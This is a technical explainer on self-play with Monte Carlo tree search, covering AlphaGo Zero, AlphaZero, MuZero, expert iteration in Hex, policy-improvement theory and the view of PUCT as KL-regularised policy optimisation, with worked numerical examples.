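# Self-play with Monte Carlo tree search as a policy-improvement operator, and whether the trained network is an optimiser

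## Self-play, tree search and the AlphaGo Zero training loop

AlphaGo Zero is a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in October 2017. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves, with no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

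AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. MCTS uses those outputs to explore sequences of future moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices, put the retrained network back into the search, and repeated the cycle. Researchers also call this pattern expert iteration. Later versions reached superhuman strength in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and set records on Atari video games.

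### Positions, policies and values

Go and chess are two-player games in which the players take turns, can both see the whole position, and want opposite results. A position s is all the information needed to determine what may legally happen next. In Go this is slightly more than the stones on the board, because the rules forbid repeating earlier board positions, so AlphaGo Zero's network receives the last eight board states and the colour to play. A move a leads from one position to the next.

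A policy is a rule giving the probability of each move in a position. The value of a position is the expected final result when play continues from there under a given policy, counting +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A value of 0.2 therefore means winning 60% of the time. Value depends on the policy, so the same position may have a value near +1 when two masters play on from it and near 0 when two beginners do. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected result of playing move a in position s and following the policy from then on.

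Given the exact action values Q of some policy, a player who picks the move with the highest value in every position will do at least as well as that policy did against the same opponent. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives the number of moves available in a Go position as around 200 and the length of a game as around 250 moves. No program can work through all the possible continuations, so it has to estimate Q from a sample of them, and the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on which ones it samples.

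### One simulation of the search

MCTS dates from 2006. In its early form, a program that reached a new position played random moves to the end of the game and recorded the winner. The "Monte Carlo" in the name refers to these random playouts. AlphaGo Zero replaces them entirely with the network's estimate, and Plaat remarks that the name has become a misnomer.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of Monte Carlo tree search that grows a tree from the current position. For every move from every position in the tree, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), the mean value Q(s,a) of the simulations that took that move, and a prior P(s,a), the probability the network gave the move before any search. It then runs simulations one after another, each with the same four steps.

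The first is selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), then does the same in the position this leads to, and so on down the tree. U is a bonus for exploration:

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant that sets the amount of exploration. This is the PUCT rule. The bonus is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the move gets more visits.

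The descent continues until it reaches a leaf, a position whose legal moves are not yet in the tree. The program expands the leaf by creating an entry with zero visits for each legal move. It evaluates the leaf with a single call to the network, which supplies the priors for the new entries and a value v for the position. In the final step, called backup, the program retraces its path, adding one to each visit count and averaging v into each Q. It switches the sign of v at every level because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

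For example, suppose c = 1 and a position has three moves and sixteen visits so far, so √N(s) = 4.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.60 × 4 / 11 = 0.218 | 0.418 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.30 × 4 / 5 = 0.240 | 0.430 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 × 4 / 3 = 0.133 | 0.183 |

The next simulation goes to B, even though A has the higher prior and the higher mean value, because B has had fewer visits relative to its prior. Suppose the simulation ends in a leaf that the network values at −0.31 for the player choosing here. B's mean value drops to (4 × 0.19 − 0.31) / 5 = 0.09 and its score to about 0.30. A's score is now about 0.42, so the simulation after that goes to A. Early in a search, these choices depend mostly on the priors. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the choices depend mostly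 on the mean values.

The older rule, UCT, has a similar bonus without the prior. The bonus is infinite for an unvisited move, so every move gets at least one try. Under PUCT, a move with a tiny prior may never be tried. Skipping such moves saves a lot of computation in a game with 200 moves per position, but it also makes the search depend on the network to select which moves it examines.

When the simulations run out, the program plays each move at the root with probability proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where N(s,a) is the move's visit count and τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. In the table, before the extra simulations, that gives 0.625 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities would be about 0.83, 0.13 and 0.03, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. Visit counts are a safer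 guide than mean values because a high mean can rest on two or three lucky simulations, whereas, as Plaat points out, a move only gathers many visits by keeping up a good value over many simulations.

### The loop

Training began with random network weights, so play was close to random at first.

The current best network plays games against itself, running a search for every move. For each move, the program stores the position s, the search probabilities π from the root, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights θ to bring its move probabilities p and value v for s closer to π and z. The search uses the new network to play more games, and the process repeats.

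The adjustment minimises a single combined loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. With the table above as a training example at τ = 1, it would push the prior of A from 0.60 towards 0.625 and that of B from 0.30 towards 0.25. The third term keeps the weights small. The result of the game does not appear in the second term, so it affects the move probabilities only indirectly, through the values that guide the search. The value v estimates how games turn out when both sides play with search, since those are the only games in the data.

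Several details keep the loop from settling too early on a narrow style of play. The temperature τ is 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, which varies the openings, and close to zero after that. The program also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that the search can still visit moves to which the network gives very low probability. After every 1,000 training steps, Silver and colleagues tested the new network in 400 games against the current best, and it had to win more than 55% of them before it generated any training data.

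Each search ran 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, from which training drew 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a small gain from each iteration, along with a rise in the quality of the self-play games.

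Silver and colleagues describe this training loop as a form of policy iteration, an old scheme that alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and using the estimates to construct a better one. They call MCTS a "powerful policy improvement operator" because it turns the network's move probabilities into stronger ones, and they call self-play with search a "powerful policy evaluation operator" because the game results are samples of the improved policy's value. Training then fits the network to the improved policy and its value, as closely as its capacity to represent them allows. They write that the search probabilities "usually" select much stronger moves than the raw probabilities do. This is an observation about this search in Go, and the paper does not prove that it holds for every position.

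### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, which runs almost the same loop on chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero predicts an expected result that allows for draws, and it drops the tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. It also drops the 55% test and continually updates a single network, always using the latest weights for self-play. With 800 simulations per move, training took 9 hours and 44 million games for chess, 12 hours and 24 million for shogi, and 34 hours and 21 million for Go, on some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. AlphaZero then lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of a single best line up to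 the root, along with any large error in that value. MCTS averages over a whole subtree, and Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network's errors tend to cancel in the average.

MuZero searches without being given the rules of the game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a perfect simulator to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal and when the game is over. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, MuZero replaces this simulator in the search with a learned function. The function takes an internal state and a candidate move and returns the next internal state. These states need not resemble a board, because training only requires that they yield accurate predictions of the policy, the value and any immediate reward. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly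 exceeded it in Go, and the same algorithm set a new record on 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches about a hundred times longer than those in training. This seems to have a limit, since *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, a later study of such models, reports that beyond a certain depth additional simulations can reduce performance.

### Loop, search, network and player

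The name "AlphaGo Zero" covers four different things, and a claim that is true of one of them can easily be false of another.

The *training loop* is the outer process of self-play, search and weight updates, which ran for days or weeks and then ended. The *tree search* is a short piece of human-written code that runs for a fraction of a second. It changes no weights, only a table of counts and averages, most of which the program discards after it moves. The *raw network* is the network that the training loop produces, choosing a move in one pass without a tree. The *full player* is the trained network combined with the tree search, and it beat AlphaGo 100–0.

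In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues write f for the network and α for the player that searches with it, with the same weights θ in both. They also entered the raw network in their tournament as a separate contestant, and it was far weaker than the full player. The tree search produces the targets that the network imitates during training, and it picks the moves in matches played after training has ended.

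AlphaGo Zero, the full player, examined about 1,600 continuations before each of its training moves. The raw network examines none in that sense, so we can't directly infer anything about it from the full player's search. MuZero differs slightly because its model of the game is inside the network, but ordinary code outside the network still selects moves, counts visits and averages values.

The tree search compares moves by their estimated consequences, as its code shows. It is much less clear what the raw network does, because nobody wrote it and it was trained to match a search's output over millions of games. It might have learned to run its own search, it might be a very good policy that contains no optimiser, or it might be close to a random draw from all the programs that would have fitted the same targets.

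## Expert iteration: a network trained to imitate a search that it guides

DeepMind and a group at University College London developed this loop independently in 2017. DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero. The London group, Anthony, Tian and Barber, applied it to the board game Hex and called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They used about 100,000 times less computation for training than DeepMind did, but they measured the effect of each part of the loop separately.

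The *expert* in expert iteration is a tree search, which is slow and strong. The *apprentice* is a neural network that learns to imitate the expert and picks a move in one fast pass. Ordinary imitation learning uses a fixed expert, such as a record of human games, whose skill limits what the apprentice can learn. In expert iteration, the apprentice also guides the search, so the expert improves as the apprentice does.

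### The algorithm

Write p for the apprentice and π for the expert. The algorithm starts with an initial network p₀ and an expert π₀ built from it. Iteration i then has four steps:

1. The apprentice pᵢ₋₁ plays games against itself without any search, and the program keeps a set of positions from those games.
2. The expert πᵢ₋₁ searches each of these positions, and the program stores the position together with the outcome of the search, for instance the visit distribution.
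3. Gradient descent trains a new apprentice pᵢ to predict the stored outcomes.
4. The program puts pᵢ into the search, which gives the new expert πᵢ.

The last step, rebuilding the expert, takes no training. The expert has no weights of its own, so the same search code just calls the better network.

The positions are collected from the weaker player, the apprentice, because it will make mistakes and reach positions that the expert would never have reached. A network trained only on the expert's games has no examples of what to do there. DAgger, an older imitation-learning algorithm, solves this by having the expert label the positions that the apprentice reaches and adding all the labels to one growing dataset. Expert iteration without step 4 is essentially DAgger. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the full player generates the games.

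Anthony and colleagues identify two quantities that set the speed of learning. One is the gap in strength between the apprentice and the expert built from it, which limits how much an iteration can gain. The other is how much of that gap the new apprentice closes by imitation. If search adds 400 Elo points to a network and training recovers three quarters of them, the next network is 300 points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale for games. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%.)

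A longer search widens the gap in strength between the search and the network, but it also produces fewer labelled positions per hour, and its choices may be harder for a network to predict. A weaker, faster search can therefore train the network better if it allows many more iterations.

### What happened in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the north and south edges with an unbroken chain, White tries to connect west and east, and exactly one of them succeeds. The 2017 experiments used a 9×9 board.

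The initial expert was MCTS with random playouts and no network, running 10,000 simulations per move. It labelled 100,000 positions, each from a different game so that the examples would be independent. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move that the search chose, and another to match the full visit distribution. The two networks had similar error rates in predicting the search's move, 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit distributions was 50±13 Elo points stronger in play.

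The likely explanation is that visit distributions indicate which mistakes matter. Suppose the search gives 5,100 simulations to one move and 4,900 to another. If the target is the chosen move, the first counts as right and the second as wrong, so the network is trained on a distinction that hardly affects the game. The visit target is 0.51 against 0.49, so confusing the two moves barely increases the loss, and the network can use its limited capacity on positions where one move is much better than the rest. Visit targets also help the network guide the next search, which needs sensible priors for all the moves, not just the best one.

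Training on three further batches of 100,000 positions, sampled from the apprentice's own play, added 120 Elo. The apprentice then won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained to imitate, which is statistically an even match. Imitation was therefore enough to match the search, at least when the search was rather weak.

The next step was to rebuild the expert by having the network guide the search's choice of moves. This guided search beat plain MCTS in 97% of games. Calling the network halved the search's speed, but that mattered little by comparison, since plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. Because the apprentice was about as strong as plain MCTS, a 97% score puts the new expert roughly 600 Elo above the apprentice, which leaves the apprentice plenty to learn in the next round of imitation.

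Anthony and colleagues also compared the full expert iteration loop with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method that makes moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Both started from the same trained network. Expert iteration produced stronger policies for the same number of network evaluations and improved steadily in all five runs. A later version that added a value network did even better, and its late apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

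The final player played MoHex 1.0, a former computer Olympiad champion with a hand-written theorem prover for discarding bad moves. With 10,000 simulations each, the new player won 75.3% of games. It won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times as long as the new player used. The new player was not yet the strongest Hex program. MoHex 2.0, which the team couldn't obtain, was about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board.

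*Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on the same game, measured how much search added to the network at several points in a training run. A tree search of 800 simulations added about 480 Elo to a network from early in the run, 240 to one from the middle and 170 to one from the end. The figures come from separate tournaments, so they are not strictly on one scale, but the decline is large. The paper also compared three kinds of search as experts. Given the same network, the best was on average only about 85 Elo stronger than the worst. The differences compounded over a whole training run, because each network learned from a slightly better or worse expert and then became part of the next expert.

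### Policy iteration and its guarantee

Expert iteration is an approximate form of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, define a policy-improvement operator as a function that takes a policy and its exact values and returns a policy whose value is at least as high for every move in every position. The values may be equal only if the original policy was already optimal. The standard example is choosing the highest-valued move in every position.

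A short theorem explains why this works. Let μ be a policy, with position values V_μ and action values Q_μ, and hold the opponent's play fixed. Suppose a new policy μ′ satisfies

Σ μ′(a|s) Q_μ(s,a) ≥ V_μ(s)

in every position s, where the sum runs over the legal moves a. In words, using μ′ for one move and then going back to μ is never worse than using μ throughout. The theorem is that μ′ is then at least as good as μ from every position, even if the player never goes back.

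For the proof, let s₀ be the current position, s₁ the next position in which the player has to move, and so on until the game ends with result z. The condition says that V_μ(s₀) is no greater than the expected value of V_μ(s₁) when μ′ chooses the move. The same holds at s₁, at s₂ and at every later position. Chaining the inequalities gives

V_μ(s₀) ≤ E[V_μ(s₁)] ≤ E[V_μ(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ E[z] = V_μ′(s₀),

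where μ′ makes all of the player's moves. The last equality holds because the expected result of playing μ′ to the end is, by definition, the value of μ′.

A finite game has finitely many policies that pick one definite move in each position, so if each iteration strictly improves the policy until no improvement is possible, the process must eventually stop at an optimal policy.

Policy iteration usually looks one move ahead at each iteration. Expert iteration would be close to this if the expert compared only the moves at the root and simulated the rest of each game with the unimproved apprentice. But MCTS also improves the choices deeper in the tree, so it evaluates a move on the assumption of better play afterwards. Anthony and colleagues therefore call it a multiple-step improvement.

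### What the approximations cost

The theorem applies only when the values are exact, the policy satisfies the condition in every position, and the player follows this policy exactly, none of which is true of AlphaGo Zero.

Take the values first. Suppose every estimated action value is within ε of the truth. The move with the highest estimate may then be worse than the best move by up to 2ε, since one value may be too high and the other too low. If a player makes T moves in the game, the same chain of inequalities only gives

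V_μ′(s₀) ≥ V_μ(s₀) − 2εT.

A game of Go has about 125 moves per player. With results between −1 and +1, an error of 0.01 in each value allows a total loss of 2.5, which is more than the difference between a certain win and a certain loss. The guarantee is therefore useless at any accuracy a network could plausibly reach. This is a worst case, and real errors rarely all point the wrong way, but the evidence that these programs improve steadily is mostly empirical.

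In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Eric Jang, an AI researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, gave an example of how the values can go wrong. Programs in self-play often resign lost games to save time. If they always resign, the training data gradually loses its examples of finished games, and the network loses its ability to evaluate late positions. The search then carries these bad values up to the root and may replace a good move from the raw network with a worse one. Jang's remedy is to play perhaps 10% of games to the end.

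The search is also approximate, since it runs a limited number of simulations. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero can fail to improve its policy when the search leaves some root moves unvisited.

Imitation adds its own error. Silver and Barreto describe the training step as a projection of the search's policy onto the closest policy that the network can represent. Closeness is averaged over the training positions, whereas the theorem's condition has to hold in every position. A network can therefore match the search closely on average and still play badly in a rare kind of position. Training on one position also changes the network's output in others, because the same weights produce the output for every position.

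AlphaGo Zero's 55% test for new networks was a partial substitute for the missing guarantee, but Anthony and colleagues found no need for one.

There are convergence proofs for related algorithms. Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, split the loop into exploration, improvement and supervised learning, and worked out what each must achieve for the whole to approach optimal play. The improvement step must bring the estimates closer to the optimal values and policy, which is a stronger requirement than beating the previous player. They showed that a version with random exploration, MCTS and nearest-neighbour prediction meets the conditions. It needs on the order of ε^−(d+4) steps to reduce the value error to ε, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about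 16,000 times as many steps. They also proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions about the game. A deep network trained on Go presumably succeeds by exploiting the game's extensive structure, which this proof does not use.

### The policy that search leaves unchanged

In a blog post from October 2017, Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher, described the goal of training as a fixed point. Treat the search as a function that takes the network's move probabilities p and returns improved probabilities π(p). Training moves p towards π(p), so it has nothing left to do once it finds a policy p* with

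π(p*) = p*.

At that point the search returns exactly the probabilities it was given, and a player could drop the search without losing anything.

Huszár noted that the search calls the network in many future positions as well as the current one, so its output depends on all of the network's weights θ, and the condition is really π(p_θ, θ) = p_θ. Each training step treats the search probabilities as a constant target, although they came from slightly older weights and will change once the weights do. There is no general guarantee that this process converges. The difference π(p) − p gives a direction for each update, but these directions need not follow the gradient of any single function, and in principle the network could cycle.

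The quality of a fixed point also depends on the search that defines it. If the search computed exact values and always chose the best move, it would leave only optimal policies unchanged. *Dual Policy Iteration* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the fast policy and the search policy as opponents in a game whose only equilibrium is for both to be optimal. With a short search, training can get stuck at a policy that isn't optimal, because the search may never visit a winning move whose prior is near zero, and the move's training target will then be near zero again. Even when the search finds a better move, it shifts only part of the probability to that move, because the exploration rule implicitly penalises departures from the prior, as *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows.

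In practice, these programs stop training well before any fixed point. The Hex networks from the end of training still gained over 100 Elo from an 800-simulation search, and AlphaGo Zero's raw network was far weaker than the full player. The networks may have been too small to represent what the search had found, or more training might have helped, but the size of the remaining gap doesn't show which.

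### Learning from search and learning from results

REINFORCE learns from self-play without any search. After a game with result z, it changes the weights in the direction

z · Σ ∇ log p(a_t|s_t),

where the sum runs over the moves a_t that the player made in positions s_t. Every move in a won game becomes more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, including the blunders of the winner and the good moves of the loser. Over enough games the accidents cancel, but it takes a great many.

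In Jang's example, two nearly identical players play 100 games, and one wins the match 51–49. Suppose each game lasts 300 moves and the extra win came from a single better move. Then only one of the match's 30,000 moves is worth learning from, and the results don't show which. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, it takes roughly 10,000 games for the difference to reach two standard errors.

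The noise also gets worse in longer games. The game's result multiplies every term of the sum, so the variance of the update includes a covariance for every pair of moves, and in the worst case grows with the square of the game's length. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) makes this point about sequences in general, and withdraws a claim from the interview that the growth comes from treating each step as a separate action.

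A tree search gives the network a target for each position it searches. The search compares the available moves, and the network learns from that comparison regardless of whether the player went on to win or lose. In the interview with Patel, Jang describes this as "one supervision target for every single action". The target is a full distribution over moves, which contains more information than a single win or loss.

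Game results still train the value estimates that the search relies on. But predicting the winner from a position is an ordinary regression problem, which the network can solve by averaging over millions of games. The search then uses those averages to compare moves. When training starts from random play, the values are meaningless and the search helps little. The network first learns to evaluate nearly finished games, where the winner is fairly obvious even if both sides have played badly. Searches from slightly earlier positions can then reach ones the network can evaluate, and useful values spread backwards through the game.

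The lower noise comes with bias. If the network overvalues a certain kind of position, every search that reaches one will repeat the error, and more simulations with the same network may not remove it. The result of a finished game is very noisy, but it is an unbiased sample of the outcomes between these players. Policy-gradient methods can also reduce their noise by comparing each result with the one expected from that position, but they then need good value estimates as well.

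### What self-play guarantees

The policy-improvement theorem assumes a fixed opponent, but in self-play the opponent changes at every iteration. A new policy that beats the old one may still lose to opponents the old one could beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock would learn to choose paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version would beat the one before, but the player wouldn't improve overall.

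With exact calculation, this can't go on for ever in a game like Go or chess, where players take turns and see the whole board, if the rules limit the length of a game. Suppose each iteration computes the exact values of the current policy playing itself, then switches to the best move in every position. After one iteration, play is perfect wherever at most one move remains, because no later choices can affect the result. After two, it is perfect wherever at most two moves remain, because the values one move later are now correct. Perfect play spreads backwards in this way until it covers the whole game. A deeper search covers more moves per iteration.

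The result is minimax play, in which each side chooses the move that is best against the best replies. By the same argument, it is the only play that exact search leaves unchanged, apart from choices between equally good moves. A minimax player is guaranteed at least the game's theoretical result against any opponent.

Convergence is harder to guarantee in games without a fixed length. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, cite a 1978 counterexample in which simple policy iteration for two players never converges. They prove that it converges in games that discount later rewards if each improvement step looks several moves ahead instead of one.

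None of this guarantees good play against every opponent when the loop is approximate. The backward argument needs correct play in all positions, but training covers only positions that occur in self-play or are close to ones that do. If the network wrongly rates a strategy as bad, neither side will use it, and the games will contain few chances to correct the mistake. Searching several replies to each move helps, but the search gets its priors for the opponent's replies from the same network.

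The usual measures of progress don't detect such a weakness. A player scores 50% against a copy of itself whatever its flaws, and a high score against the previous version shows only that it beats that version. The relevant measure is the Nash gap, which *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) defines as the total the players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's policy. It is zero only at an equilibrium, which in Go or chess means that each side already gets the best result it can against the other. Nobody can compute the gap exactly for full-size Go, but researchers can get a lower bound by training an opponent to beat a fixed program. Such opponents have defeated superhuman Go programs.

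## The search as regularised policy optimisation

AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the search's visit shares. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues at DeepMind showed that these shares approximate the policy that maximises estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the prior, even though the search code only counts visits and averages values.

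Nobody designed the search to solve this problem. DeepMind presented the PUCT rule as a variant of an older rule with proven guarantees. But Weichart (2025) points out in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that DeepMind never published a complete proof, and that PUCT's exploration bonus differs from the older rule's. Researchers generally assume that DeepMind found the formula by experiment.

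### The objective

A position in the tree has |A| legal moves, and N simulations have passed through it so far. Each move a has a prior p(a) from the network and an estimated value q(a) from the search. A candidate policy y assigns probability y(a) to each move, and its estimated value is Σ q(a) y(a).

Maximising this value alone would put all the probability on the move with the highest q, which is rash if that q comes from three or four simulations. The remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as y moves away from the prior. The penalty here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

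KL[x, y] = Σ x(a) log(x(a) / y(a)).

KL[x, y] is zero when x and y are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. With two moves, if x is (0.5, 0.5) and y is (0.99, 0.01), KL[x, y] is 1.61 and KL[y, x] is 0.64. If the second probability in y drops to zero, KL[x, y] becomes infinite, while KL[y, x] only rises to 0.69.

The full objective is to choose y to maximise

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ KL[p, y], where λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

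and c is the exploration constant from PUCT. Once N is well above the number of moves, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N. With three moves and c = 1.25, it is about 0.10 after 150 simulations and 0.01 after 15,000. A short search therefore keeps the policy close to the prior, and a long one lets the values decide.

### The solution

Raising y(a) slightly changes the objective at the rate

q(a) + λ p(a) / y(a).

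At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every move. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from a move with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Call the common rate α and solve for y:

y*(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a)).

The probabilities have to add up to 1, and this determines α. It must be larger than every q(a), since no probability can be negative. As α increases from the highest q towards infinity, the sum of the y*(a) falls steadily from infinity to zero, so exactly one value of α works. There is usually no neat formula for it, but a program can find it quickly by repeated halving, because it always lies between the largest q(a) + λp(a) and the largest q(a) plus λ. Multiplying the solution through by α − q(a) and adding up over the moves also gives

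α = Σ q(a) y*(a) + λ,

so α is the estimated value of the new policy plus λ.

For example, suppose three moves A, B and C have priors (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and estimated values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), with c = 1.25 and N = 150. Then λ ≈ 0.10 and α ≈ 0.653, and the solution is

- A: 0.10 × 0.6 / (0.653 − 0.5) ≈ 0.393
- B: 0.10 × 0.3 / (0.653 − 0.6) ≈ 0.568
- C: 0.10 × 0.1 / (0.653 − 0.4) ≈ 0.040.

The search reverses the network's ranking by making B more likely than A, which raises the policy's estimated value from 0.52 to about 0.553. Always playing B would give 0.6, but the penalty prevents this for now.

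The estimated value can never fall. The prior is itself one of the candidate policies, with a penalty of zero, so the best policy must score at least as well:

Σ q(a) y*(a) ≥ Σ q(a) p(a) + λ KL[p, y*].

This is the improvement condition from policy iteration, with the search's estimates in place of exact values.

The formula also describes what happens when the loop repeats. If the network learned the solution perfectly, and the next search had the same λ and found the same values, the new solution would be about (0.225, 0.761, 0.014). After another round under the same conditions, it would be about (0.120, 0.875, 0.005). The change in each round is limited, but the changes accumulate and stop only when all the moves that still have some prior probability have the same estimated value.

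### Why the visits follow the solution

In this notation, PUCT selects the move with the highest score q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)), where n(a) is the move's visit count. Let

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

be the visit share, with one extra visit credited to every move to avoid dividing by zero. Then the PUCT score is exactly

q(a) + λ p(a) / π̂(a).

This is the rate from the previous derivation, with the visit shares in place of y. PUCT therefore sends each simulation to the move where adding probability would improve the objective fastest.

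Grill and colleagues make this precise in Proposition 1 of their paper. If we treat the visit counts as real numbers, PUCT selects the move for which a small increase in n(a) raises Σ q(a) π̂(a) − λ KL[p, π̂] the most. An extra visit to one move also slightly lowers the shares of all the others and changes λ, but these effects contribute the same amount whichever move gets the visit, so only the PUCT score differs between moves.

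Proposition 2 is that the selected move never has more than its prescribed share: π̂(a) ≤ y*(a). The proof takes a few lines. From the solution, q(a) = α − λ p(a) / y*(a). Substituting this into the PUCT score gives

score(a) = α + λ p(a) × (1/π̂(a) − 1/y*(a)).

A move with less than its prescribed share of visits therefore scores above α, and a move with more than its share scores below α. The visit shares and the prescribed shares both add up to 1, so at least one move is at or below its prescribed share and scores at least α. The highest-scoring move must then also score at least α, so it can't be above its share.

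The earlier three-move PUCT example can be used as a check. It had priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, values of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.05, visit counts of 10, 4 and 2, and c = 1.

| Move | Visit share π̂ | Prescribed share y* | PUCT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.579 | 0.637 | 0.418 |
| B | 0.263 | 0.303 | 0.430 |
| C | 0.158 | 0.060 | 0.183 |

Here α is about 0.398. A and B are below their prescribed shares of visits and score above α, while C is above its share. PUCT selects B because the score depends on the shortfall relative to the prior, which is larger for B, even though A has the larger absolute shortfall.

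### How closely they follow it

If the solution stayed fixed during the search, the visits would approach it about as fast as whole numbers allow. Grill and colleagues prove that in this case no visit share differs from its prescribed value by more than

(|A| − 1) / (|A| + N).

The argument is by induction. The search visits a move only when the move is at or below its prescribed share, so one visit can take it at most 1/(|A| + N) above that share, where N includes the new visit. Visits to other moves shrink its share, so no move ever exceeds its prescribed share by more than this bound. A move can fall below its prescribed share by at most the total amount by which the other |A| − 1 moves exceed theirs.

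With three moves and 150 simulations, the bound is 0.013. In the example with values (0.5, 0.6, 0.4), the visits would come to roughly 59, 86 and 5. With 200 moves and AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, the bound is 0.11, which is rather loose for any single move, although it's a worst case. The extra visit per move also matters more in this case, because these visits make up 200 of the 1,800 counted, and AlphaZero's real training target doesn't include them.

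The assumption of a fixed solution does not hold in a real search, because λ shrinks with every simulation and the values change whenever a result comes back. When two good moves have similar values, the solution can be quite sensitive to these changes. Suppose that in the same example, after 59, 86 and 5 visits, the next simulation goes to B and returns a result of −0.4. B's mean value drops from 0.6 to about 0.589, and its prescribed share drops from 0.568 to 0.54. The visit also raises B's actual share from 0.569 to 0.571. Removing the difference would take about eight simulations of the other moves if nothing else changed.

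Proposition 2 guarantees that each visit goes to a move that isn't already over its target share, but there is no proven limit on how far the visits can lag behind those shares at any given moment. The visits match the shares more closely as the value estimates settle. Danihelka and colleagues note that the approximation error is large when there are few simulations.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the two policies are close in ordinary conditions. Grill and colleagues modified a small version of MuZero to use the exact solution y* in place of visit shares, and tested it on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions. At 50 simulations per move, neither using y* as the training target nor using it to choose the moves played made a noticeable difference, as one would expect if the visit shares at the root were already a good approximation. Sampling moves from y* inside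 the tree did help a little. Grill and colleagues explain that positions deeper in the tree get far fewer simulations than the root, so the visit shares there are less accurate.

### The opposite direction, and UCT

The penalty in the objective is KL[p, y], with the prior first. Many other methods use KL[y, p], with the new policy first. In that case the solution is a softmax:

y(a) ∝ p(a) exp(q(a) / λ).

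In the example, this gives about (0.41, 0.56, 0.03), close to (0.393, 0.568, 0.040). The difference matters when λ is small. The next table shows both solutions for the same priors and values after 150 and 15,000 simulations.

| Move | Prior | Value | KL[p, y], N = 150 | Softmax, N = 150 | KL[p, y], N = 15,000 | Softmax, N = 15,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.413 | 0.059 | 0.0001 |
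| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.936 | 0.9999 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.005 | one in a billion |

Under KL[p, y], the penalty becomes infinite if a move with a positive prior gets zero probability, and a bad move's share falls only in proportion to λ. After 15,000 simulations, about 75 would still have gone to C. Under the softmax, the share falls exponentially, so the search would effectively stop trying C.

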